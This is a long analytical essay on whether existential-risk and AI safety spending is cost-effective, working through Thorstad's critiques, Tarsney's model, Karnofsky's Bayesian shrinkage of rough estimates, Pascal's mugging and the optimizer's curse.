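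Five million expected lives saved per basis point of risk reduction is far from astronomical, but it is about six times the 800,000 saved when only people alive today are counted. At $5,000 per life, the break-even price of a basis point rises from $4 billion to $25 billion. Even at the $10 billion per basis point implied by Greaves and MacAskill's low inputs, AI safety spending would save a life for $2,000, about half the cost of saving one with malaria nets. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, and that some of this work may be worth funding for the sake of present people alone. He disputes the claim that it is many orders of magnitude better than everything else.

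Future centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people will be alive or their lives will be better. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, its square or its cube:

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
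| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth helps a great deal when the risk is low and much less when it is high. At 20% per century, humanity has about a one in 5 billion chance of surviving 100 centuries, so it is unlikely to reach the centuries that are worth most. Lowering the risk in all future centuries doesn't help much either. Permanently cutting it by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth five ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine tenths, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries.

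### If the danger passes

The result changes greatly if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. This is the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and a project cuts it by two percentage points. If every later century is just as dangerous, the cut is worth 0.1v. If the risk drops to 0.01% per century after this one, surviving is worth v for this century and 9,999v for the rest, so the same cut is worth

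0.02 × 10,000v = 200v,

or 2,000 times as much. At 10 billion lives per century, 10,000v is 10¹⁴ lives, which is Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure for the future population. A donor who multiplies a reduction in this century's risk by 10¹⁴ is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that later centuries will be about this safe.

The hypothesis needs the dangerous period to be short as well as the later risk to be low. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and the later risk is s per century, the value of the cut is

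f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is at most f × v. The second term accounts for nearly all the value in the optimistic cases, and it shrinks by a fifth with each additional century at 20% risk. The table applies the formula to the same two-point cut.

| Risk per century afterwards | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
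| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily risk of death. One faces it only for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so she should do almost anything to improve her odds. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he might as well enjoy the time he has.

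### Reasons to doubt that it will pass

People who think existential risk is high today usually blame new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why, and Thorstad examines three explanations.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad complains that neither says much about what this would involve or how it would lower the risk, so he tries to fill in the details. One form of wisdom would be unity among nations. A government that cared about everybody would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as India or China, which each have over 15%. He concludes that unity could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to decision-makers, far less than the hypothesis needs. This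 argument is weak because risk need not fall in proportion to concern. If rivalry between countries causes much of the danger, for instance by rushing them into building weapons or AI systems, unity could remove that cause.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise explanation. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying, so a rational society moves workers and research from consumer goods to safety. In his model, risk rises with consumption and falls with safety output. If the benefit of extra consumption falls fast enough, and consumption does not raise the risk much faster than safety work lowers it, the best policy eventually drives the risk towards zero and gives humanity a substantial chance of surviving for billions of years.

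Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts that it applies to the largest risks. Consumption causes climate change, but technology causes the risks from AI and engineered pathogens. Safety research can also be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks nobody should develop one for now. Real societies also may not follow the best policy, because safety benefits the whole world and each country would rather leave the cost to others.

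The third explanation is that humanity will spread to other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. This would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. An AI system able to take over the Earth could probably defeat a colony on Mars too. Settlements many light years apart would be much safer, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years. If the dangerous period lasts that long, reducing risk this century would lose most of its value, as the last columns of the table show.

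### Advanced AI as the way out

Thorstad sets aside a fourth explanation in a footnote as too large for the paper. Advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one body that can manage every other risk. This is a serious omission for anyone funding AI safety because, if this explanation is right, AI is both the main danger and the reason to expect safety afterwards.

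The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses this possibility in a reply to Thorstad. It distinguishes risks that continue for as long as humanity is exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from risks that come with a transition. A superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it first appears, but if humanity survives that period, the danger may not return. It may also be impossible to build one, in which case there was never any danger from it. Neither case fits a model in which humanity faces the same risk every century.

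This point strengthens the case for AI safety work even if nothing ever makes humanity perfectly safe. Suppose AI accounts for 19 of this century's 20 percentage points of risk and its share disappears afterwards, leaving 1% per century from everything else. Surviving this century is then worth 100v, and the two-point cut is worth 2v, twenty times its value under constant risk. Reaching 200v would also require something to suppress the remaining risks almost entirely and permanently. The post's author thinks a benign superintelligence or space settlement might do this, and he puts the probability that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he called the estimate his "subjective judgement", though he was fairly confident that 0.5% was too low.

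Such a credence has a large effect. A donor who gives the time of perils a probability of 5%, with a risk of 0.01% per century after this one, and otherwise expects 20% for ever, should value the two-point cut at

0.05 × 200v + 0.95 × 0.1v ≈ 10.1v.

That is a hundred times its value under constant risk, and 99% of it comes from the hypothesis the donor thinks is probably false. A credence of one in 2,000 would double the value under constant risk. So to establish his conclusion for someone who maximises expected value, Thorstad would need to show that the hypothesis is extremely unlikely, and his doubts about the evidence do not show this. There is a separate dispute about whether so small a credence should have so much influence.

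Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk has a similar effect. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought Stern's figure at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%, almost entirely because the lower rate might be correct.

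### Corrections to published estimates

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) applies this reasoning to other people's figures. The journal *Ethics* published it in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

One of its targets is Nick Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ lives, and 10⁻⁸ of them is 100 million. Thorstad objects that this treats the risk over the whole billion years as a single quantity that people today can reduce. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries, humanity needs a risk per century, r, low enough that

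(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10⁻⁸,

which means less than about two in a million. That is around 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists expect this century, and future generations would have to keep it that low. If people today can change only this century's risk, and r is 20% in every century, a cut of 10⁻⁸ saves 50 lives instead of 100 million.

The arithmetic behind both numbers is correct. Bostrom's number is right if later centuries will be safe anyway, and the lower one is right if they will be as dangerous as this one. So this correction, too, depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which the paper mostly leaves aside.

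The next correction is for background risk, the risk from everything a project does not address. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if spending $250 billion on biosecurity lowered the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its existing level. They assumed a population of 10 billion lasting a million years, or 10¹⁶ years of life, but did not allow for the chance that something else kills everyone first. Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, and then also assumes that the project lowers biological risk only in this century. The rows use Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three ways of estimating biological risk.

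| Biological risk per century | Original cost per year of life | With 20% total risk | Also counting only this century's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

The 2023 paper prints the $0.50 as $5.00, which does not follow from its inputs. Adding the total risk makes saving a year of life about 400 times as expensive, and the two changes together make it about 2,000 times as expensive. GiveWell's best charities save a year of life for roughly $100, so biosecurity goes from clearly better than those charities in most cases to worse in every case. If the total risk is 1% instead of 20%, adding it makes almost no difference, and the two changes together raise the cost about a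 hundredfold.

The estimated value of biosecurity work falls so much here because most of the assumed 20% risk comes from other dangers. The estimate falls less for a project that reduces the largest danger. If AI accounts for nearly all of the 20% and will threaten humanity only once, little background risk remains to cut short the future that AI safety work protects.

### How many people there will be

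Thorstad's last correction is to the size of the future population. The large estimates given earlier multiply the number of people a region could support by the time humanity might live there. Demographers instead ask how many children people will have. The world average has fallen from more than five per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and in most rich countries it has been below two for decades. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world average settled at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. An average of 1.8 would still give only about 30 billion.

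Geruso and Spears's projection implies 20 to 30 billion future people. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure, 10¹⁴, is over 3,000 times as many, and the 5 × 10¹⁶ that Will MacAskill has used as an illustration is more than a million times as many. On the low inputs in Greaves and MacAskill's AI calculation, safety spending beats malaria nets once 25 billion lives are at stake. Adding the 8 billion people now alive to Geruso and Spears's projection gives 28 to 38 billion, so AI safety would still come out slightly ahead before any allowance for background risk.

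Birth rates could recover, perhaps because groups with large families grow as a share of the population, or because technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline so far. These are good reasons not to count on a recovery soon, but they are much weaker evidence about the next ten thousand years. A modest chance of a recovery is again enough to change the result. A 5% chance of a stable population of 10 billion for a million years implies at least 5 × 10¹² expected future lives, over 150 times the demographers' projection.

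The projection also covers only humans. Thorstad points out that digital minds programmed to value expansion might come much closer than humans do to the largest population their environment could support. If such minds matter morally, they could make up most of the total, and he leaves readers to judge the implications. The population correction is therefore weakest in the futures that many people working on AI risk care about most.

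*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), also rejects the paper's conclusion but calls Thorstad's objections "consistently thoughtful and interesting". A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* complained that academic critics of longtermism, including Thorstad, pay too little attention to the chance that their models are wrong. The commenter preferred the work of the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who includes uncertainty about future risk in the calculation.

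### How long an effect has to last

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether people can predict their effect on the far future well enough for its size to matter. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health programmes, which would produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs, years of life weighted by health). The other is making humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. For the second, he counts only the benefits after those thousand years.

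Those benefits last until an event makes the earlier success irrelevant. Humanity might die out later anyway, or another intelligent species might have taken its place if it had died out earlier. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant yearly rate r, which has the same effect as discounting a grant's future benefits at that rate.

He deliberately makes the grant look weak. He supposes that if everyone on Earth did nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion QALYs a year, as he assumes it does today, the grant adds

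2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion = 0.00012 QALYs

for each year the effect lasts. To match the health programmes, it has to last about 83 million years on average, so r must be below 0.000000012.

Space settlement makes the condition much easier to meet. In another version of the model, humanity spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star it reaches supports 300 million people. The number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time. Thorstad reworked this version so that settlers spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on, which slows expansion to a two-hundredth of the speed of light.

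| Assumptions | Grant wins if the yearly rate is below | Equivalent risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 0.000000012 | 0.00012% |
| Earth only, with a more effective grant and a richer future | 0.006 | 45% |
| Space settlement at a tenth of light speed | 0.000135 | 1.34% |
| Space settlement at Thorstad's speed | 0.0000145 | 0.145% |

In the second row, the grant is 5,000 times as effective as in the first, and life on Earth produces 100 times as much value. Together these changes make the threshold 500,000 times easier to meet, and neither is extreme compared with other estimates. Tarsney's original grant costs $5 quadrillion per basis point of risk removed, while Greaves and MacAskill's low inputs imply $10 billion. At their price, the threshold would be 0.006 even with no improvement in life on Earth, provided the reduction in this century's risk persisted through the whole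 thousand years.

Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to choose a single value of r and check it against the threshold. In the settlement model, over much of the range, making r ten times lower makes the grant about 10,000 times as valuable, so low values of r contribute far more to the expected value than their probability suggests. He gives the settlement model a probability of only one in 1,000 and, within it, gives the same probability to r being one in a million per year or lower, so the probability of both is one in a million. If both hold, the grant is worth 47 million times as much as the health programmes. This case alone therefore makes the grant's expected value 47 times that of the health programmes.

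He concludes that the case for longtermism survives if one simply maximises expected value, though he is uneasy that it relies on tiny probabilities. The million-dollar grant has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of deciding whether humanity lasts the thousand years, and on some reasonable views its advantage over health programmes depends on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less.

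## Why rough estimates should be discounted towards a prior

In a 2011 post on the GiveWell blog, Karnofsky argues that if an estimate is rough and unusually high, a donor should expect the true value to be lower, even if the estimate is unbiased. Better inputs would not fully answer this objection to taking the estimates literally.

One of his examples is a choice between two restaurants. One has three online reviews averaging 5 stars, and the other has 200 averaging 4.75. Karnofsky thinks the second should rank higher, although its average is lower. BeerAdvocate, a site where people rate beers, dealt with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all with the site's average score of 3.66. The same rule gives the restaurants

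(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 ≈ 3.97 and (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66)/210 ≈ 4.70.

The number ten is a judgement call. Karnofsky believed the site had once used a higher number, and that after the site lowered it, little-known beers with high ratings overtook the mainstream ones at the top of the list.

Toby Ord gave another example in the comments. If somebody scores 150 on an IQ test, you should expect a lower score on a second test. This holds even if the test is unbiased, meaning that each person's scores would average out to their true level over many attempts. Far more people have a true level of 140 than of 160, so a score of 150 is more likely to come from someone at 140 who got lucky than from someone at 160 who got unlucky. Similarly, a donor with an unbiased estimate needs to know the average true value of all the options that would receive that estimate, which is different from the estimate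 itself.

### The formula

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. Suppose that the donor's prior for an option's true value t is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The estimate x equals t plus a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation e. By Bayes' rule, the probability of t after seeing x is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting x if t is true:

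exp(−(t − m)²/2s²) × exp(−(x − t)²/2e²).

Multiplying these two bell curves gives another bell curve, with mean

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²).

The adjusted estimate is the average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Moving an estimate towards the prior mean in this way is called shrinkage. It raises estimates below the prior mean and lowers those above it.

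In Karnofsky's illustrations, the prior has a mean of 0, which stands for an average use of the money, and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. The adjusted value falls to 1 if the error's standard deviation is 3, and to about 0.1 if it is 10, in which case the donor should nearly ignore the estimate.

The formula gives donors a reason to investigate. If a check confirms the estimate of 10 and reduces its error from 3 to 1, the option's adjusted value rises from 1 to 5. A donor who takes estimates literally would value the option at 10 both before and after the check. Karnofsky complained that such donors have too little reason to question an impressive figure, and that charities have no reason to show them anything that might lower it.

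Someone with almost no prior could take a rough estimate more or less literally. In the formula, a prior with a standard deviation of 100 leaves an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 almost unchanged, at 9.9. Some donors reply that they are in this position, but Karnofsky thinks nobody is that ignorant, because everyone has some experience of how much their own actions achieve.

### Pascal's mugging

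In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a huge number of people if you refuse. If you take expected values literally, you should pay as long as the number of threatened victims is large enough, however unlikely the threat is. Karnofsky presented this thought experiment as the absurd extreme of the reasoning he was criticising.

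He used the formula to avoid this conclusion. Suppose the stranger's claim implies that paying is worth X, but the claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky therefore set the standard deviation of the error at X. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is

(X/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

| Claimed value X | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
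|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted value | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Once X exceeds 1, a larger claim results in a lower estimate after adjustment towards the prior. Karnofsky found this sensible, and said he would worry more about a stranger who threatened to kill an animal than about one who threatened an astronomical number of people.

In a follow-up post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, he applied the same model to charities with several independent estimates that agree. With K estimates of X, each with an error also equal to X, the adjusted value is KX/(X² + K), which is at most √K/2. This maximum is 0.5 for one estimate, 1 for four and 5 for a hundred. He concluded that when information is poor, donors should examine a charity from many angles instead of refining one calculation. But he doubted that several formal estimates of the same charity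 would be independent, because they tend to use the same data and simplifications.

Larger claims get a smaller adjusted value in this model because the error grows as fast as the claim. With a fixed error of 10, the adjusted value would be X/101, which rises with X. When the error equals X, the stranger is only about 1.65 times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if the true value is 0, so the claim is almost worthless as evidence. This assumption about error describes a mugger fairly well, since he can just as easily name a larger number, but it describes an analyst less well, since an analyst has to derive the number from something.

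Ron Noble, a reader, pointed out another odd feature of the model. Because it treats error as symmetrical, an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 allows a 2.3% chance that the true value is below −1,000. The model therefore implies that the better a charity looks, the more harm it might do. Karnofsky replied that all models are simplifications and that nobody had proposed a better one that led to different conclusions.

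### Charities that differ by powers of ten

A normal prior is a poor fit for charities. Carl Shulman objected in the comments that it makes outstanding charities practically impossible. A normal prior puts the chance of a charity being more than four standard deviations above average at about one in 30,000, and more than seven at about one in 780 billion. A donor with this prior would not believe that any programme was 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, even with overwhelming evidence. Shulman thought smallpox vaccination and the plant-breeding research behind the Green Revolution showed that such programmes exist. Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally use a normal prior for lives saved, and suggested applying the formula to logarithms instead.

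Suppose the typical option has a value of 1 and the prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two thirds of options are between a tenth and ten times as good as the typical one. Somebody claims that an option is a million times as good, with an error of two orders of magnitude. Measured in powers of ten, the adjusted value is

(6/2²) / (1 + 1/2²) = 1.2,

so the median is 10^1.2, or about 16. The mean is about 130, because the distribution has a long right tail. Under the same prior, the average option is worth 14 before anyone has estimated it, so the millionfold claim raises the expected value only about ninefold.

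The discount is severe, but larger claims still have higher expected values after adjustment. A claim of a trillion has an adjusted median of about 250 and a mean of about 2,100. Larger claims have lower expected values only if the error, measured in orders of magnitude, also grows with the claim. If the error is as large as the claim itself, so that a claim of a million has an error of six orders of magnitude, the expected value peaks at about 22, for claims of around 500, and then falls towards 14 as claims get larger.

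Another reader, Guy Srinivasan, noticed that "unbiased" is ambiguous. The figures above assume that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If it is correct on average, the figures become more than eight times as large. But with an error of two orders of magnitude, being correct on average would mean that the typical estimate is 40,000 times too low, which is hard to believe of people promoting a cause.

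Ord thought that even a log-normal prior makes extreme values too unlikely, and he used a mixture that included power laws. Karnofsky conjectured that his conclusions would hold as long as the prior chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. This is correct in his model of the mugging. When X is enormous, the claim is about equally likely to be made under any true value the donor considers plausible, so it changes almost nothing and the donor's estimate returns to the prior mean. But if the prior chance falls more slowly, for example as 1/√X, the prior mean is infinite and the adjusted value grows without limit. Karnofsky said that priors of this kind have strange and problematic implications, but those implications do not make the priors wrong about how much good actions can do.

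### What to compare AI safety with

To choose a prior, a donor must decide which other options resemble the one in question. Karnofsky asked whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, health charities, all charities, or all altruistic spending, and pointed out that nobody has the average for any of them. AI safety is even harder to place. A donor might compare it with all donations, with scientific research, or with past attempts to prevent predicted disasters, and each comparison would give a different prior.

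Nick Beckstead, another commenter, agreed that donors should shrink their estimates but doubted that this would make work on existential risk less cost-effective than work on global health. He thought that any reduction in extinction risk would do an astronomical amount of good, and he saw no reason to be shocked if people could achieve a very small reduction. Karnofsky answered that all giving opportunities are an important reference class for setting the prior. He argued that rough calculations would have predicted enormous value for many past actions, few of which had produced it. His prior was therefore narrow enough to discount claims like "1% chance of saving the world" substantially.

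The width of the prior matters a great deal. David Barry, a reader, took the published estimate for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, to be $100 per life saved. He assumed that this figure described the best 5% of them. If the middle 95% of these charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, which was his reading of GiveWell's view, the typical charity saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of only ten, the typical charity saves a life for about $260.

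The same method can be applied to AI safety. NunoSempere's median of about $27 million per basis point equals $33 per present life saved, which makes technical safety research 150 times as cost-effective as malaria nets at $5,000 per life saved. If the range reported with the median is a 90% interval, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.86 orders of magnitude. The table gives the expected value after shrinkage, as a multiple of the value of nets. Its last column allows for a larger error, because the 0.86 figure covers only uncertainty about the four inputs.

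| Typical option in the reference class | Spread of the prior | Error of 0.86 orders | Error of 2 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as nets | 1 order | 55 | 23 |
| As good as nets | 0.5 orders | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| A hundredth as good as nets | 1 order | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| A hundredth as good as nets | 0.5 orders | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The first row is hard to believe, because a prior that wide implies that a randomly chosen option would be, on average, 14 times as good as nets. In the other rows, AI safety ranges from about eight times as good as nets to a thirtieth as good. All of them start from the same estimate, and nobody has data that would settle which row is right.

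### The best of many estimates

Donors usually compare several options and fund the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that an option chosen this way tends to do worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is often one with a large upward error.

Suppose a donor considers ten options that are all worth exactly zero, and estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is 1.54 on average, so a donor who picks that option and takes the estimate literally will expect a benefit that doesn't exist. The average is 0.56 with two options and 1.16 with five.

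Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out a short proof that unbiased estimates never produce the opposite effect. Call the option with the highest estimate A and the truly best option B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most as high as B's. So the overestimate for A is at least as large as the overestimate for B:

A's estimate − A's true value ≥ B's estimate − B's true value.

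The right-hand side is zero on average, because B's estimate is unbiased and B is the best option whatever the estimates turn out to be. The left-hand side must therefore be zero or more on average.

Disappointment is smaller when the options really do differ in value, but the reduction is less than the original paper reported. In *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the case of three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the error apart. In this case, the donor picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average, not by 0.22 as the original paper reported.

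Shared errors also reduce the bias that comes from picking the option with the highest estimate. If two equally good options each have an even chance of looking too good or too bad, at least one will look too good 75% of the time when their errors are independent, and 50% of the time when they always err in the same direction. Most estimates for AI safety grants use similar figures for the probability of catastrophe and the value of the future. An error in those figures raises or lowers all of the estimates together, so it does little to distort the choice between grants, but it can distort the choice between AI safety and other causes.

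Rough estimates can greatly exaggerate the differences between causes. If ten speculative causes were all exactly as good as malaria nets, and their estimates had independent errors of two orders of magnitude, the highest estimate would typically be about 1,200 times the true value, since 10^(1.54 × 2) ≈ 1,200. NunoSempere's median estimate puts AI safety research at 150 times as good as nets, so selection alone could produce a lead of that size. AI safety could also have the highest estimate because it is the best cause, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the lead.

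In his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse makes forecasts too optimistic but does not necessarily lead to bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the options share the same prior, shrinking the estimates towards that prior lowers the high ones without changing their order, so the donor should still choose the option with the highest estimate. If some estimates are much less reliable than others, shrinking them can change the order.

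In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated this with 15 "grounded" and 15 "speculative" programmes. Both groups' true effects came from the same distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million, but the errors were four times as large for the speculative programmes. The averages in the table follow from these assumptions.

| | Grounded | Speculative |
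|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 50 | 200 |
| Average estimate for the best-looking of 15 | 194 lives | 388 lives |
| Weight on the estimate after shrinkage | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average true effect of that programme | 155 lives | 78 lives |

The programme with the highest raw estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and choosing it was wrong in most of those cases. After shrinkage, the best choice was a grounded programme 90% of the time, and it was the better type in about three quarters of cases.

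A commenter in the forum discussion *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that the same thing happens when effective altruists compare causes, because they are far less certain about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people.

However, the simulation assumes that the true effects of speculative programmes vary no more than those of grounded ones. If these effects had a standard deviation of 400, the weight on their estimates would be 0.8, and the best-looking of the 15 speculative programmes would save about 620 lives on average, four times as many as the best-looking grounded programme. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* argued that heavy shrinkage requires errors about as large as the true differences between options, and that this is rare when a few options are vastly better than the rest. This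 is a good objection when the errors are moderate and normally distributed, but an AI safety estimate multiplies several rough guesses, so its errors can also span orders of magnitude.

### Whether anyone can make the correction

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which the decision-maker states a prior for the options' true values, describes how accurate the estimates are, and ranks the options by their adjusted means instead of the raw estimates. If the prior and the stated accuracy are right, the chosen option's true value will not, on average, fall short of its adjusted mean. Luke Muehlhauser called this solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

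Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that discounting estimates towards a prior is usually unworkable. Its author worked at GiveWell for about two and a half years, mostly in charge of its main cost-effectiveness analyses. He accepts that the correction may work well for an organisation that has recorded many predictions and measured the results. But nobody has rigorously measured most philanthropic programmes, and many of the causes effective altruists care about are new. He argues that treating all outcomes as equally likely doesn't supply the missing prior, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".

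Karnofsky agreed that a formal adjustment is rarely reasonable. He thought his prior drew on experience of many kinds of cases, and that writing down only the parts he could name and justify would make it less accurate. Coverage Critic finds this odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula, however weak its justification. If Karnofsky can't describe his, it argues, he is using ordinary critical thinking and shouldn't call it Bayesian. Karnofsky could answer that people often judge cases well without being able to describe how. But then the formula supports scepticism in general and can't be used to check how much of it he applies.

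Karnofsky's preference for intuition has another weakness. A reader, Tobi Fankhänel, cited research by the psychologist Robyn Dawes in which very simple formulas, with weights that nobody had optimised, predicted outcomes better than experts' overall judgement in many fields. Karnofsky replied that such formulas are very different from explicit expected-value calculations, which are often complicated and use guesses as inputs. That is true, but a crude fixed rule for shrinking estimates might still do better than his intuition.

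Gelman and two colleagues, working independently of Smith and Winkler, proposed estimating the prior from the estimates themselves, a method called hierarchical Bayes. If errors are independent of true values, the variance of the estimates is the sum of the true variance and the error variance. In titotal's simulation, the estimates for speculative programmes have a variance of 50,000, of which 200² = 40,000 comes from error. The remaining 10,000 is the true variance, so the weight is 10,000/50,000 = 0.2.

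This requires knowing the size of the errors, and a small mistake about their size can change the weight a lot. If the donor thinks the error is 180 instead of 200, the weight rises to 0.35, and if the donor thinks it is 220, the weight falls to 0.03. An evaluator of malaria programmes can estimate the errors from repeated trials, but nobody has ever compared a prediction with the result for grants that might prevent extinction.

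titotal describes this as a trap, because a correction for unreliable estimates adds more unreliable numbers. The post notes that GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly because of such difficulties. GiveWell does multiply the main result for deworming by 0.13, since it comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment, and it believes that its close scrutiny of programmes already reduces the problem. titotal is not fully convinced, because one programme can remain much more uncertain than another after equal scrutiny.

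Ben-Haim's lecture notes suggest a way to avoid the prior altogether. The donor sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error and still reach it. In the simplest version, an option's robustness is

(estimate − minimum) / size of the error.

With a minimum of 100 lives, this ratio is (194 − 100)/50 ≈ 1.9 for the best-looking grounded programme in the simulation and (388 − 100)/200 ≈ 1.4 for the best-looking speculative one, so the donor picks the grounded one. With a minimum above about 129 lives, the donor picks the speculative one. The donor no longer needs a prior but still has to know how large the errors are, and the choice of minimum can change which programme they pick.

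Coverage Critic's objection is convincing against anyone who claims to know the right weight, but it is a poor reason to use the raw estimate. Using the raw estimate means giving it a weight of 1, which in the formula implies that the estimate contains no error or that the donor has no prior. A donor who knows only that the weight is below 1 and that the prior mean is below the estimate can conclude that the raw estimate is too high.

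### Why assuming that 99% is wasted is different

Many people who suspect that an estimate is too optimistic multiply it by a round number such as 1% or 10%. Karnofsky objected that these discounts don't account for how rough the estimate is or how far it is from the prior.

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for AI safety, a trillion lives per $100, is 40 trillion times their figure for malaria nets. The ratio would still be 400 billion if 99% of the money were wasted, or 4 billion if there were a 99.99% chance that the whole argument is wrong.

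On a logarithmic scale, a flat discount subtracts the same amount from every estimate, while shrinkage removes a share of each estimate's distance from the prior. The next table uses a prior centred on the value of nets with a spread of one order of magnitude, and estimates with an error of two orders of magnitude. All figures are multiples of the value of nets, and the last column gives medians.

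| Claimed value | After a flat 99% discount | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 16 |
| 40 trillion | 400 billion | 525 |

If this prior is right, the flat discount reduces the modest claim much more than shrinkage does, and reduces the largest claim far too little. To match shrinkage in the last row, a donor would have to assume that all but one part in 76 billion was wasted.

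A flat discount is still correct when an argument has the same chance of being sound whatever number it produces, and is worth nothing if it is unsound. If that chance is 1%, the argument's expected value is 1% of the number. Ord had used a calculation like this in a paper about the chance that an argument is flawed. He told Karnofsky that it was consistent with Bayesian probability and didn't assume a normal or log-normal prior. They therefore disagreed about whether an argument becomes less likely to be sound as its conclusion gets larger. A mugger's argument clearly does, but Greaves and MacAskill's number is so large mostly because of their estimate of the future population, which does not depend on anything a charity says about its own work.

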